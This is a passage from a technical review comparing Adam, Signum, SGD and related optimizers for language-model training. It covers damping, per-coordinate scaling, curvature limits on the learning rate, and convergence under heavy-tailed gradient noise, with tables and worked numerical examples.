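Each new gradient contributes to $s^2$ through its distance from the previous momentum, so $s^2$ measures how badly the momentum has been predicting the next gradient. They also derived $(m, s^2)$ from statistical inference, as the mean and variance of a Gaussian that adapts to each new gradient while staying close to the previous Gaussian.

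*The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that $v$ is guaranteed to be at least $m^2$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. With other settings, the "variance" $v - m^2$ can be negative and the step can exceed $\eta$, as it does under Adam's defaults when a gradient arrives after a long run of zeros.

That case also shows how damping affects features that appear rarely. In a model that doesn't reuse its input vectors in the output layer, a parameter in an uncommon word's input vector has a gradient of exactly zero whenever the word is absent from the batch. After one nonzero gradient, the momentum decays but keeps its sign, so Signum moves the parameter by a full $\eta$ at every step until the word appears again. With $\beta = 0.95$, Adam's first step is only $0.22\,\eta$ and each later step is 2.5% smaller than the last, for a total of about $9\,\eta$. If the word appears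 once in 1,000 steps, Signum moves the parameter more than a hundred times as far in response to the same gradient. This may account for part of Signum's deficit, although the comparisons with Adam don't isolate this effect.

### Is the damping a measure of confidence?

A common reading of the formula is that Adam takes shorter steps where it is less sure of the sign. Suppose the sign of a noisy gradient is positive with probability $\rho$. Its expected value is then $2\rho - 1$, which is also the fixed number closest to it in mean squared error. If the noise is Gaussian and the mean is $z$ standard deviations from zero, then

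$$2\rho - 1 = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + z^2}}$$

With $z = m/s$, the right-hand side is Adam's step. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, review this argument and build an optimizer on it. But it fits the sign of a single batch's gradient, whereas Adam moves in the direction of the momentum, which averages over many batches and is less noisy. For $\beta = 0.95$ and independent noise around a constant mean, the momentum's standard deviation is only about 0.16 of a single gradient's. This makes a large difference:

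| $s/\lvert m\rvert$ | Adam's step | $2\rho-1$ for one batch | $2\rho-1$ for the momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

In the middle row, the momentum has the right sign about 98% of the time, yet Adam takes a third of a full step. If the probability of having the right sign were all that mattered, that step would be far too small.

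In *Clarifying Shampoo*, Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026) object to the variance account on related grounds. If we find the scaling factor that brings the stochastic gradient closest to the true sign, then apply that factor to the momentum, the step has size $m^2/v$. The size of Adam's step is the square root of that. In the middle row, this rule gives 0.10 instead of 0.32, so Adam damps too little under this version of the account but too much under another.

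They also show that noise doesn't fully explain the benefit of per-coordinate scaling. They trained without momentum on a small set of images and computed every gradient on all the data, which removes the batch noise. RMSProp still converged faster than sign descent. The gradient also changes because the parameters move, and $s^2$ includes this change too. For example, a parameter might bounce between the walls of a narrow valley, with gradients that alternate between +1 and −1. With $\beta = 0.95$, its momentum settles at about ±0.026. Signum still takes full steps in alternating directions, while Adam takes 0.026 of a step and the bouncing dies down. Lowering the learning rate for that parameter alone would have the same effect.

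### Does the damping have to vary?

The simplest way to imitate the damping is to replace $s^2$ with a fixed constant $c$, which makes the step $m/\sqrt{m^2 + c}$. Orvieto and Gower tried this and got little or no gain over Signum. A single constant doesn't suit all parameters because their gradients differ in size. Suppose two parameters both have $s = 3\lvert m\rvert$, but $m = 1$ for the first and $m = 0.001$ for the second. Adam damps both steps to 0.32. With $c = 9$, the first parameter still moves by 0.32, but the second moves by only 0.0003 and is practically frozen. With $c$ a million times smaller, the second moves by 0.32, as it does under Adam, but the first is practically undamped.

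Orvieto and Gower give the example of a nine-dimensional quadratic loss whose curvature differs widely between groups of parameters. The variance estimate also differs between groups and changes during training, so no single constant suits every group throughout the run.

An older experiment points the other way. In *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) computed Adam's damping factors as usual, then shuffled them randomly among the parameters. The steps were as varied as before, but each parameter received a factor computed for another. Training went much as it did with ordinary Adam, and they concluded that adapting to individual parameters plays a secondary role. Zhao and colleagues note that the earlier comparisons of Adam with sign methods used vision or masked language models and generally tuned few settings, so the experiment would be worth repeating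 on a modern language model with careful tuning.

In text generation models, the gap persists at sizes above the 160 million parameters that Orvieto and Gower tested. Eschenhagen and colleagues trained Llama-style models with both optimizers, tuning the learning rates and averaging constants, and averaged the final perplexity over ten random seeds. A token budget of 1× is the usual compute-efficient amount for the model's size. The last column converts the perplexity gap into a loss gap.

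| Parameters | Token budget | Sequences per batch | AdamW | Signum | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 million | 1× | 64 | 27.09 | 29.19 | 0.07 |
| 320 million | 1× | 256 | 27.74 | 31.38 | 0.12 |
| 320 million | 8× | 256 | 20.93 | 21.50 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 billion | 1× | 256 | 15.96 | 16.96 | 0.06 |

At a fixed batch size, the gap halves when the model is five times larger, and it falls to a quarter when the smaller model trains on eight times as many tokens. So the damping seems to matter less in longer runs, though four settings are too few to establish a trend.

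### Two 2026 attempts to replace the second average

Zhou and colleagues measured the ratio $s^2/m^2$ in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They multiplied it by $(1-\beta)/\beta$, which removes most of its dependence on $\beta$, and called the result $y$. The distribution of $y$ across parameters hardly changed between early and late training or between tasks. Most values were in single digits, with a long tail of large ones, and the distribution stayed close to that of $2/Z^2$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

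The theory predicts that curve if the true average gradient is zero and the momentum consists of leftover noise. The close match suggests that, for most parameters at most steps, the consistent part of the gradient is small compared with the noise that survives the averaging. Under this distribution, with $\beta = 0.95$, the median parameter has $s$ about nine times as large as $\lvert m\rvert$, so a step of 0.10 is close to typical.

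Replacing $y$ with a constant turns Adam into Signum with a smaller learning rate. The constant that preserves the average step is a little above 3, so at $\beta = 0.95$ Signum should use about 0.13 times Adam's learning rate. This agrees well with published tuning results. In Orvieto and Gower's main setting, the best learning rates were 0.008 for Adam and 0.001 for Signum, a ratio of 0.125. Zhao and colleagues, using a coarser grid, found a ratio of 0.1 for their smallest model and about 0.3 for the larger ones. In learning-rate sweeps on a 20-million-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues found that constants of 3 and 5 best preserved the range of learning rates that works for Adam.

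The varying term is needed to match Adam's loss. With a constant $y$, the optimizer is Signum, and even a well-tuned Signum reaches a higher loss than Adam. The constant helps predict where to search for the learning rate, but it doesn't close that gap.

Another experiment in the same paper better shows how precise the damping has to be. Zhou and colleagues rounded $y$ to the nearest of 16 fixed levels between 0.25 and 64, which at $\beta = 0.95$ correspond to steps between 0.03 and 0.42 of full size. In pretraining, the loss curve nearly matched full-precision Adam's. In the two kinds of fine-tuning, the rounded version sometimes lagged at first but later often matched Adam or slightly beat it. Adam therefore needs only a rough estimate of how noisy a parameter is.

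A parameter with a very consistent gradient has $y$ near zero and would take almost a full step without rounding, but rounding limits it to at most 0.42 of one. Under the $2/Z^2$ curve, about one parameter in 200 falls below the lowest rounding level. The average loss didn't suffer, but a feature carried by those few parameters could still have taken longer to learn.

Dadsetan and colleagues took the opposite approach, trying to estimate confidence better than Adam does. Their optimizer, ZEMA, computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. For every parameter, it divides the mean of these gradients by its standard error to get a $z$-score, then converts that into a step of $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt{2})$. It then averages the steps over time. ZEMA stores one number per parameter instead of Adam's two and takes 4.6% more time per step.

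The $z$-score depends on how many examples agree and hardly at all on the size of their gradients. If only one example in the batch has a nonzero gradient for some parameter, $z$ is exactly 1 regardless of the gradient's size, and the step before averaging is 0.68. If four examples have the same nonzero gradient and the rest have none, $z$ is about 2 and the step is 0.95.

In a replication of the 160-million-parameter setting, ZEMA reached a perplexity of 22.18, against 22.79 for AdamW and 25.25 for Signum. AdamW and Signum ran at the learning rates that were best in the original study, and ZEMA used the same rate as AdamW. ZEMA's lead over AdamW is weak evidence that its estimate is better, because Orvieto and Gower had obtained 21.86 with Adam in nominally the same setting, so this AdamW baseline may have underperformed. The lead also depends on when training stops. AdamW was 21.5 points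 ahead after 0.26 billion tokens, and ZEMA overtook it only after about 1.1 billion of the 3.2 billion training tokens. On a 9-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, the two performed equally well by the end of training.

ZEMA is also relevant to why taking signs before averaging did so badly in Orvieto and Gower's comparison. ZEMA also averages last, but it does about as well as Adam, and its step for a weak signal is nearly proportional to $z$. Averaging last is therefore probably harmless as long as each step still reflects the signal's strength.

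For LoRA fine-tuning, Dadsetan and colleagues tuned each optimizer on three Llama models and one Qwen model. AdamW beat ZEMA in all sixteen comparisons, but never by more than 0.05 points of perplexity. Signum did worse than AdamW on every Llama model and about as well on the Qwen model, so the value of damping itself varies by model.

### The output layer and the normalization parameters

Dadsetan and colleagues checked how often each optimizer's step had the same sign as the gradient on the full dataset. During pretraining, ZEMA's rate of agreement was 9 to 12 percentage points higher than AdamW's on the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There was no clear difference on the other weight matrices they examined. The output layer also behaves differently from other layers in experiments that remove the separate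 scales of individual parameters.

Zhao and colleagues tested Adalayer, a version of Adam that keeps a single average squared gradient for each layer. All parameters in a layer then share one effective learning rate, and within the layer the steps are proportional to the momentum, as in SGD. Adalayer beat SGD but did worse than Adam, and it worked well at fewer learning rates. Giving each token's weights in the output layer their own scale removed most of the difference between Adalayer and Adam. The resulting learning rates differed between tokens by several orders of magnitude, probably because some tokens are much more frequent than others. Making the same change in the input layer had no significant effect.

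The corrected Adalayer gave the other weight matrices very similar learning rates. To test whether these matrices need any scaling, Zhao and colleagues trained them using SGD with momentum and kept Adalayer for the output layer. This worked better than using SGD for every parameter, but training became unstable at high learning rates. The instability came from layer normalization, which brings activations to a standard size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. Adalayer had given these factors much smaller learning rates than the matrices, so a rate that suited SGD on the matrices was too high for the factors. Using Adalayer for both the output layer and the normalization factors let the hybrid match or nearly match full Adalayer in models with 150, 300 and 600 million parameters.

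The reverse arrangement, with adaptive scaling on the matrices and SGD on the output layer and the normalization factors, performed worse than full Adalayer, even though the matrices hold most of the parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a control with a single learning rate, since the hybrid's separate rates for its two halves may have given it an unfair advantage, even though only SGD's was swept. They measured gradient sizes by running 1,000 batches through the untrained model, then froze the scales of all layers except the output layer and the normalization factors. The 150-million-parameter model almost matched full Adalayer, and the 300-million-parameter model nearly matched Adam's best result. When they froze every scale, training quickly diverged. When only one of the two exceptions kept adapting, whether the output layer or the normalization factors, the smaller model still reached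 its best loss, but over a narrower range of learning rates.

Zhao and colleagues call adaptation in both places necessary for performance and stability. That last result is stronger evidence that adaptation is needed for stability than for the best achievable loss. A small gap to Adam remained in most of these experiments, which they attribute to some matrices needing finer scaling.

### How many separate scales does a model need?

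*Adam-mini* (2024) looks within matrices, dividing the parameters into blocks and giving each block one learning rate based on the mean of its squared gradients. The blocks follow the structure of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient of one parameter changes when another parameter changes. Parameters in a block interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with those in other blocks.

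Separate scales are of little use within such a block, and a small example shows why. If two parameters don't interact and have curvatures of 100 and 1, dividing each step by the parameter's own scale removes the imbalance. But suppose the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The loss is then 199 times as steeply curved along one diagonal as along the other, even though each parameter has a curvature of 1 on its own. Rescaling individual parameters can't fix that. The Adam-mini researchers ran a test on real blocks, replacing the individual scales in one block at a time with a single learning rate. This always performed at least on par with Adam, and better for most blocks. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) restates the conclusion that different blocks need different learning rates, but that more rates within a dense block don't necessarily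 help.

Kalra, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?*, used $v$ itself to decide which parameters can share a scale. For each row or column of a weight matrix, they divided the squared mean of the entries of $v$ by their variance. A ratio well above 1 means that the entries are similar and one number can replace them. Unlike the standard deviation that Mukherjee and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, this ratio doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients.

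In GPT-style models, the vectors of different tokens needed different scales, but the entries within each vector could share one. These models used the same matrix for input and output, so the measurement doesn't show which role requires the separate scales. Zhao and colleagues' failed correction of the input layer suggests that the output role does. The query and key matrices, which determine where each attention head looks, needed separate scales for different heads. The feed-forward layers were easier to compress. The normalization factors of the feed-forward layers could share a scale, but those of the attention layers and the final normalization layer could not.

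Their optimizer, SlimAdam, applies these rules. On a model with 124 million parameters, it matched Adam's loss and its tolerance of different learning rates with 98% of the separate scales removed. At Adam's best learning rate, however, the ratio had indicated that only about 35% could be removed. Much of the variation in $v$ is therefore unnecessary for good training, and a low ratio doesn't prove that a layer needs individual scales.

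Kalra and colleagues found lower ratios throughout in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on an instruction dataset, the ratios for queries and keys were well below 1. Fine-tuning may need finer scaling than pretraining does, or the measure may overstate that need here too.

### What this implies for features in different layers

Signum and SlimAdam simplify Adam in nearly opposite ways. Signum gives all parameters equal steps and drops the damping. SlimAdam keeps the differences between groups, but within a group, parameters with larger momentum move further. Both come close to Adam's loss, and both prevent one token, head or layer with enormous gradients from determining the step size for all the others. We can reasonably infer that this accounts for most of the improvement in loss from per-coordinate scaling.

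An optimizer with shared scales can weaken a behavior that Adam would strengthen, even if the two lower the loss equally well over a whole run. Consider again the model with two parameters and a gradient of $(100, 1)$, and a behavior whose score has the gradient $(0.1, -1)$. If both parameters share a scale, the root mean square of the gradient (about 70.7), one step changes the score by $-0.13\,\eta$. With separate scales, the change is $+0.9\,\eta$. If the parameters belong to different groups, the two optimizers agree.

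The effect of scaling on a feature should therefore depend on where its parameters are and which others they compete with. If a feature depends on one token's output vector, it competes mainly with the vectors of other tokens, so any optimizer with a scale per token should keep it from being crowded out. A feature that depends on a few weak coordinates inside a feed-forward matrix competes with the other coordinates in that matrix, and training the matrix with SGD could delay the feature or favor a different one without visibly changing the average loss. These are predictions from the update rule. The experiments with Adalayer, Adam-mini and SlimAdam did not test them, because they compared losses rather than individual features.

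Zhao and colleagues found adaptive scaling most important for the output layer and the normalization factors. In Dadsetan and colleagues' LoRA fine-tuning runs, as in many others, both stay frozen, and the trainable parameters are small matrices added beside the attention and feed-forward weights. If Adam makes a difference to what such a model learns, the cause has to be an imbalance among the gradients of these added matrices. It can't be unequal updates to the output vectors of common and rare tokens, because those vectors stay fixed.

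## What happens when a few coordinates carry most of the gradient?

At a single training step, some parameters have gradient coordinates thousands of times larger than others. *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers* (Pan and Li, 2023) examines SGD's momentum in a transformer learning to translate. Half of the coordinates were between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$ in size. A small fraction reached $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$, and these made up most of the momentum vector's length. One coordinate of $10^{-2}$ adds as much to the squared length as a hundred million coordinates of $10^{-6}$.

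### Three kinds of heavy tail

Researchers call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. They also use the term for gradient noise and word frequencies, and a remedy for one of these may not help with another.

Pan and Li's measurement compares different parameters at one step. Gradient noise is the variation between batches when the weights are fixed, and it is heavy-tailed if it is small for most batches and very large for a few. Word frequencies are a property of the data, not of training, and they are heavy-tailed because a few words make up much of any text while most words rarely occur.

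Gradient noise, unequal coordinates and uneven word frequencies can each occur without the others. A gradient that is identical at every step has no noise, but its coordinates can still be very unequal. Uneven word frequencies are one cause of this inequality, but Adam's advantage over SGD doesn't depend on them. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that Adam still beats SGD on genome data, where the vocabulary is small and all tokens are about equally common.

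### One large coordinate against a hundred small ones

Suppose a model has 101 parameters and no noise. Its descent direction, the negative gradient, has one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 0.05. The large entry contributes 100 of the total squared length of 100.25, or 99.75%.

In case A, a feature depends only on the hundred small entries, and moving any of those parameters by 1 strengthens it by 1. In case B, the parameter with the large entry also matters, and moving it by 1 weakens the feature by 1. With a learning rate of 1, a single step has these effects:

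| Optimizer | Large entry of the step | Each small entry | Length of the step | Feature, case A | Feature, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10 | 0.05 | 10.01 | +5 | −5 |
| SGD, global clipping at 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| SGD, coordinate-wise clipping at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | +5 | +4.95 |
| Sign descent | 1 | 1 | 10.05 | +100 | +99 |

In case A, SGD moves the feature by 0.50 per unit of step length and sign descent moves it by 9.95. SGD is slow because nearly all of its step goes to a parameter unrelated to the feature. A learning rate about 20 times larger would make up for that, if the large coordinate remains stable at that rate.

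In case B, a higher learning rate makes SGD weaken the feature faster. Global clipping doesn't help, because it doesn't change the step's direction. Clipping each coordinate at 0.05 makes SGD strengthen the feature instead. Capping only the large entry, one of 101, at any value below 5 is enough, because the small entries together contribute +5.

Case B can be less severe over a longer run than it appears in the table. The large parameter weakens the feature only while that parameter is changing. Once it reaches its best value, only the hundred small entries remain in the gradient. If every optimizer ends up at the same weights, SGD just learns the feature later. The difference is permanent only if training stops early or the data allow several solutions.

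The distinction matters for any claim that a feature needs an adaptive optimizer. For instance, if a few large LoRA gradients kept SGD from transferring a hidden trait, tuning the learning rate could let SGD transfer it in case A but not in case B.

### What caps SGD's learning rate

Whether SGD can use a rate 20 times larger depends on curvature. Suppose the loss for one parameter is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so a step of SGD gives

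$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda$, the factor in brackets is below −1 and every step overshoots by more than the last. Suppose the large coordinate has $\lambda = 1$ and starts 10 units above its minimum. A learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. A learning rate of 20 moves the coordinate to −190 and then to 3,610, measured from the minimum.

SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters, so the parameter with the highest curvature limits how large that rate can be. Pan and Li illustrate this with the function $100x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2$. The first coordinate has a curvature of 200, which limits the learning rate to 0.01. At that rate, each of the other coordinates shrinks by only 2% per step and takes about 34 steps to halve. Clipping only the first coordinate would allow a much larger rate.

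With many interacting parameters, $\lambda$ becomes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness. In real networks, the sharpness changes during training. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) recounts that Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch training typically runs at the limit, $\eta \approx 2/\lambda$, a regime called the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that large networks often cross this boundary without becoming unstable. The curvature at the start therefore doesn't determine the highest usable learning rate. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), with small batches the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, rather than the sharpness, settles at $2/\eta$.

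Adam has a limit of the same kind, but for a rescaled curvature. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives it as

$$\lambda_{\max}\!\left(P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}\right) = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $P$ is the diagonal matrix of Adam's denominators. The left side divides each parameter's curvature by its typical gradient size. In the 101-parameter example, the large coordinate's curvature of 1 becomes 0.1. If the small coordinates have a curvature of 0.005, theirs also becomes 0.1, and no parameter holds back the others. This works only because the parameter with the large gradient also has the large curvature. Pan and Li infer that the two tend to go together in transformers.

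The last factor in the formula comes from momentum, and it equals 19 when $\beta_1 = 0.9$. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) isolated this effect. For both SGD and Adam, a larger momentum constant allowed a larger learning rate before training diverged. At a low learning rate of 0.0001, changing Adam's $\beta_1$ made little difference to the loss. Momentum therefore seems to help mainly by allowing larger steps.

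Pan and Li compared optimizers by computing the curvature along the direction of each one's step. At one point in the translation run, it was 8.67 for SGD and 0.25 for Adam. Clipping the largest 10% of SGD's coordinates reduced its value to 0.53, so a minority of coordinates caused most of the high curvature. Clipping helps because halving an entry that dominates the step halves its contribution to lowering the loss but removes three quarters of its curvature penalty. However, this measure does not reliably predict which optimizer trains best. Adafactor's value was about 4,000 times lower than Adam's, yet Zhao and colleagues found that the two reach about the same loss on language models.

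The cap also operates between whole blocks of parameters. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* reports that SGD keeps up with Adam on convolutional image networks, whose blocks have similar curvature, but falls behind when the blocks' curvatures differ, as in transformers. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) derives a compatible theoretical result, in which the bound for SGD depends on a quantity weighted by the blocks' gradient sizes and the bound for sign-based methods does not.

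### How much of the gap comes from the cap?

If the cap is the main reason SGD does badly in pretraining, stabilizing the few parameters that impose it should make SGD do well. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Llama-style models with batches of half a million to a million tokens.

Adam and SGD with momentum took steps of very different sizes on a 130-million-parameter model. SGD diverged at learning rates above 0.5. Adam's nominal rate was only 0.003, but after dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ it multiplied the momentum by an average of 100 to 10,000, depending on the layer and the stage of training. By the end of training, Adam had moved about 1,300 units from its starting weights, and SGD had moved 34.

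Large batches make this worse for SGD. Averaging over more examples removes noise and leaves a shorter gradient, while the weights stay the same size. The weights were on average 5,900 times as long as the gradient with 64 sequences per batch, and 58,000 times as long with 65,536. At the larger ratio, a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights by less than one part in 100,000 per step. This fits the earlier finding that SGD falls further behind Adam as the batch grows.

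Two problems kept SGD from training at a higher learning rate. The gradients of whole layers occasionally spiked, mostly early in training, and in the output layer the vectors of frequent tokens had much larger gradients than the rest. Glentis and colleagues addressed the first by limiting the size of each layer's update, and the second by limiting the norm of the momentum for each token's output vector. With both limits, SGD trained at learning rates of 100 to 300. The table gives validation losses.

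| Parameters | Adam | SGD | SGD with both caps | SGD's learning rate, without and with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 | 0.5 and 100 |
| 350 million | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.85 | 0.5 and 200 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 | 0.5 and 300 |
| 7 billion | 2.21 | 3.48 | 2.26 | 0.25 and 300 |

For the largest model, SGD's loss fell from 57% above Adam's to 2.3% above it. Both caps were necessary. With only the cap on layers, the 130-million-parameter model diverged at a learning rate of 1. With only the cap on token vectors, it reached a loss of 4.52 at a learning rate of 1 but diverged at 5. Either irregularity alone was therefore enough to limit the learning rate of the entire model.

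These percentages make the remedy look somewhat better than it is, because the uncapped SGD was unusually weak. At the smallest model size, its loss was almost 2 higher than Adam's. In Orvieto and Gower's runs on a model of similar size, SGD with ordinary global clipping had a loss about 0.55 higher than Adam's, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and sequence lengths. The remaining gap of 0.13 is also about twice the gap between Signum and Adam in those runs. Still, capped SGD came much closer to Adam than SGD does in most large-batch comparisons, without keeping a running estimate of any parameter's gradient size.

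During 98% of training, the caps affected fewer than 100 of the 32,000 token vectors, and most of the time they affected no layer at all. After an unstable early phase, the capped step pointed in nearly the same direction as the original step, with a cosine similarity close to 1. So for the training loss, SGD seems mostly to need larger steps in roughly the direction it already takes, which is case A.

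That conclusion doesn't extend to particular features. In the 101-parameter example, capping the large entry at 4 instead of 10 gives a step whose cosine similarity with the old one is 0.997. But in case B, the new step strengthens the feature by 1, while the old step weakened it by 5. Steps in similar directions can have opposite effects on a feature because the cosine mostly reflects the large coordinates. Glentis and colleagues compared losses and benchmark scores. In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that their theory does not describe how a model learns rare tokens over the course of training.

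### Is noise the real cause?

Zhang and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2019, based on noise over time. They froze the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet-50 at their initial weights and measured how far each batch's gradient was from the full gradient. ResNet-50's distances clustered around a typical value, while a few of BERT's were far larger than the rest, and BERT's estimated variance hadn't settled even with close to ten million samples. SGD traditionally does well on image classifiers like ResNet-50 and badly on BERT.

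A short calculation shows how such noise could hurt SGD. Let the loss be $w^2/2$, so that the gradient is $w$ plus noise $\xi$ with mean zero. After one step,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_{t+1}^2\big] = (1-\eta)^2\, w_t^2 + \eta^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\xi^2\big]$$

If the noise has infinite variance, the right side is infinite for any fixed learning rate. Nearly every run can still go well, because extremely rare events can make an average infinite. But one bad batch can make SGD move the parameters arbitrarily far, and clipping prevents this. Zhang and colleagues proved that SGD with global clipping converges under heavy-tailed noise, as fast as any method can in the worst case.

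Their own experiments suggested that noise didn't fully explain the gap between SGD and Adam, because clipping sped up SGD without closing it. Language and image tasks also differ in many ways besides noise. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the role of noise directly by computing each gradient on essentially the whole dataset to remove the noise. They used two image tasks and three language tasks, including training small transformers on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and tuned the step size separately for every batch size.

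On the language tasks, Adam's advantage over SGD stayed the same or grew as larger batches reduced the noise. It should have vanished if it came from coping with noise. At intermediate batch sizes, Adam made more progress per step as the noise fell, while SGD followed nearly the same curve at every batch size. The result also held without dropout, the other source of randomness in these models.

Kunstner and colleagues then tried two simpler rules with momentum, sign descent and normalized gradient descent, the second of which rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length. Normalization helped, but its benefit levelled off as batches grew. With full batches, sign descent closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam and sometimes beat Adam. They took the signs before averaging, the order that did badly in Orvieto and Gower's runs. That order does little harm here, presumably because there is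 no batch noise to flip the signs from step to step.

These experiments measured training loss on small models, and Kunstner and colleagues don't rule out that heavy-tailed noise matters for small batches. Other evidence makes it unlikely that this noise explains Adam's advantage over SGD at small batch sizes. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD performs about as well as Adam with small batches, where noise is greatest. Yadav and colleagues found that sign descent beats gradient descent even with exact gradients, in a language model reduced to learning only overall token frequencies.

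*Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) measured the gradient noise in a language model with 70 million parameters, and the results were consistent with a tail index of about 1.5. The tail index $p$ is the highest power of the noise that has a finite average, so anything below 2 means infinite variance. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (Oowada and Iiduka, 2026) notes that the variance can't literally be infinite in a training run on a fixed dataset, because a finite number of examples always has a finite variance. But the variance may grow with the dataset and be too large for theory that relies on it to be useful.

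### What theory proves about Adam under heavy-tailed noise

Several papers from 2026 ask how fast optimizers converge when $p$ is below 2. Most of them bound the sum of the absolute values of the true gradient's coordinates, averaged over $T$ steps. The best possible rate for this kind of problem is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert_1 \;\lesssim\; T^{-\frac{p-1}{3p-2}}$$

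With $p = 2$ the exponent is −1/4, so halving the gradient takes 16 times as many steps. With $p = 1.5$ it is −1/5, and halving takes 32 times as many.

In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) proved that Signum, Lion and Muon reach this rate. Their proof allows the noise in a coordinate to grow with that coordinate's gradient, as it did when they trained a small GPT-2 model. Signum needs no clipping because each step moves a parameter by at most $\eta$, however extreme the batch.

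Adam is harder to analyze because an outlier affects its denominator for many steps. Suppose a parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and a single batch gives −1,000. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the momentum has the wrong sign for 44 steps. Signum then takes full steps in the right direction again. But the outlier raises Adam's $\sqrt{v}$ to about 32, and 1,000 steps later the parameter still moves at only 5% of the full rate. One outlier can therefore suppress a weak, consistent signal in the same coordinate, even though per-coordinate scaling protects that signal from large gradients in other coordinates. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common choice for language models, most of the effect is gone after about 200 steps.

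*Open Problem* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, asks whether AdamW can nevertheless match the sign-based methods. It proves the fast rate for a weighted version of the gradient, in which a coordinate counts less when Adam's step for it is small. This weighted gradient can be small even when some coordinates have large gradients, and the paper constructs examples in which this happens when Adam's denominator retains past gradients for a long time.

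*Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Kim and Fan, 2026) answers part of the question by analyzing $\epsilon$, the small constant in Adam's denominator. Adam reaches the best convergence rate if each parameter has its own $\epsilon$, chosen from known bounds on that parameter's noise and curvature. When all parameters share one $\epsilon$, as they do in practice, no choice of learning rate, betas and $\epsilon$ guarantees that rate for problems of every size. A shared $\epsilon$ is enough when noise and curvature are spread fairly evenly across parameters, but the uneven gradients Pan and Li measured suggest that transformers don't meet this condition.

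AdaGrad, which sums squared gradients instead of averaging them, also has a guarantee. Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, proved that it converges without modification when $p$ is above 4/3, but that it can't generally reach the best rate. For $p = 1.5$, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the results compare as follows:

| Optimizer | Known rate | Increase in steps to halve the gradient |
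|---|---|---|
| Signum, Lion | $T^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| Adam, separate $\epsilon$ for each parameter | $T^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| Adam, shared $\epsilon$ | $T^{-1/6}$ at best, if the number of parameters is unlimited | at least 64 times |
| AdaGrad | $T^{-1/12}$ or better | at most 4,096 times |

Two other results cover Adam only under restrictive conditions. Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved convergence for a version that divides the entire momentum by one number, so the result doesn't cover per-coordinate scaling. Oowada and Iiduka analyzed the usual version, but their proof assumes that $\beta_1$ shrinks toward zero during training. Under the standard smoothness assumption on the loss, it also requires $p = 2$, which excludes noise with infinite variance.

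We don't yet know whether Adam with ordinary constant settings is slower than Signum on a model of fixed size, because Kim and Fan's hard problems have more parameters the longer the run. The theory also doesn't explain the experiments, since it predicts that Signum does at least as well as Adam, while Adam does slightly better in the most careful comparisons. The choice of $\epsilon$ determines the result in the proofs, but it hardly mattered in Orvieto and Gower's runs unless it was very large.

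A strong guarantee about the gradient can hold even when a feature hasn't been learned. Suppose that in the 101-parameter example the large coordinate has reached its minimum and the small ones haven't moved. The squared length of the gradient, which Oowada and Iiduka bound, has dropped from 100.25 to 0.25, so training looks almost finished. But the sum of absolute values has dropped only from 15 to 5, and the remaining third comes entirely from the coordinates the feature depends on.

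## Why does gradient descent learn rare words late?

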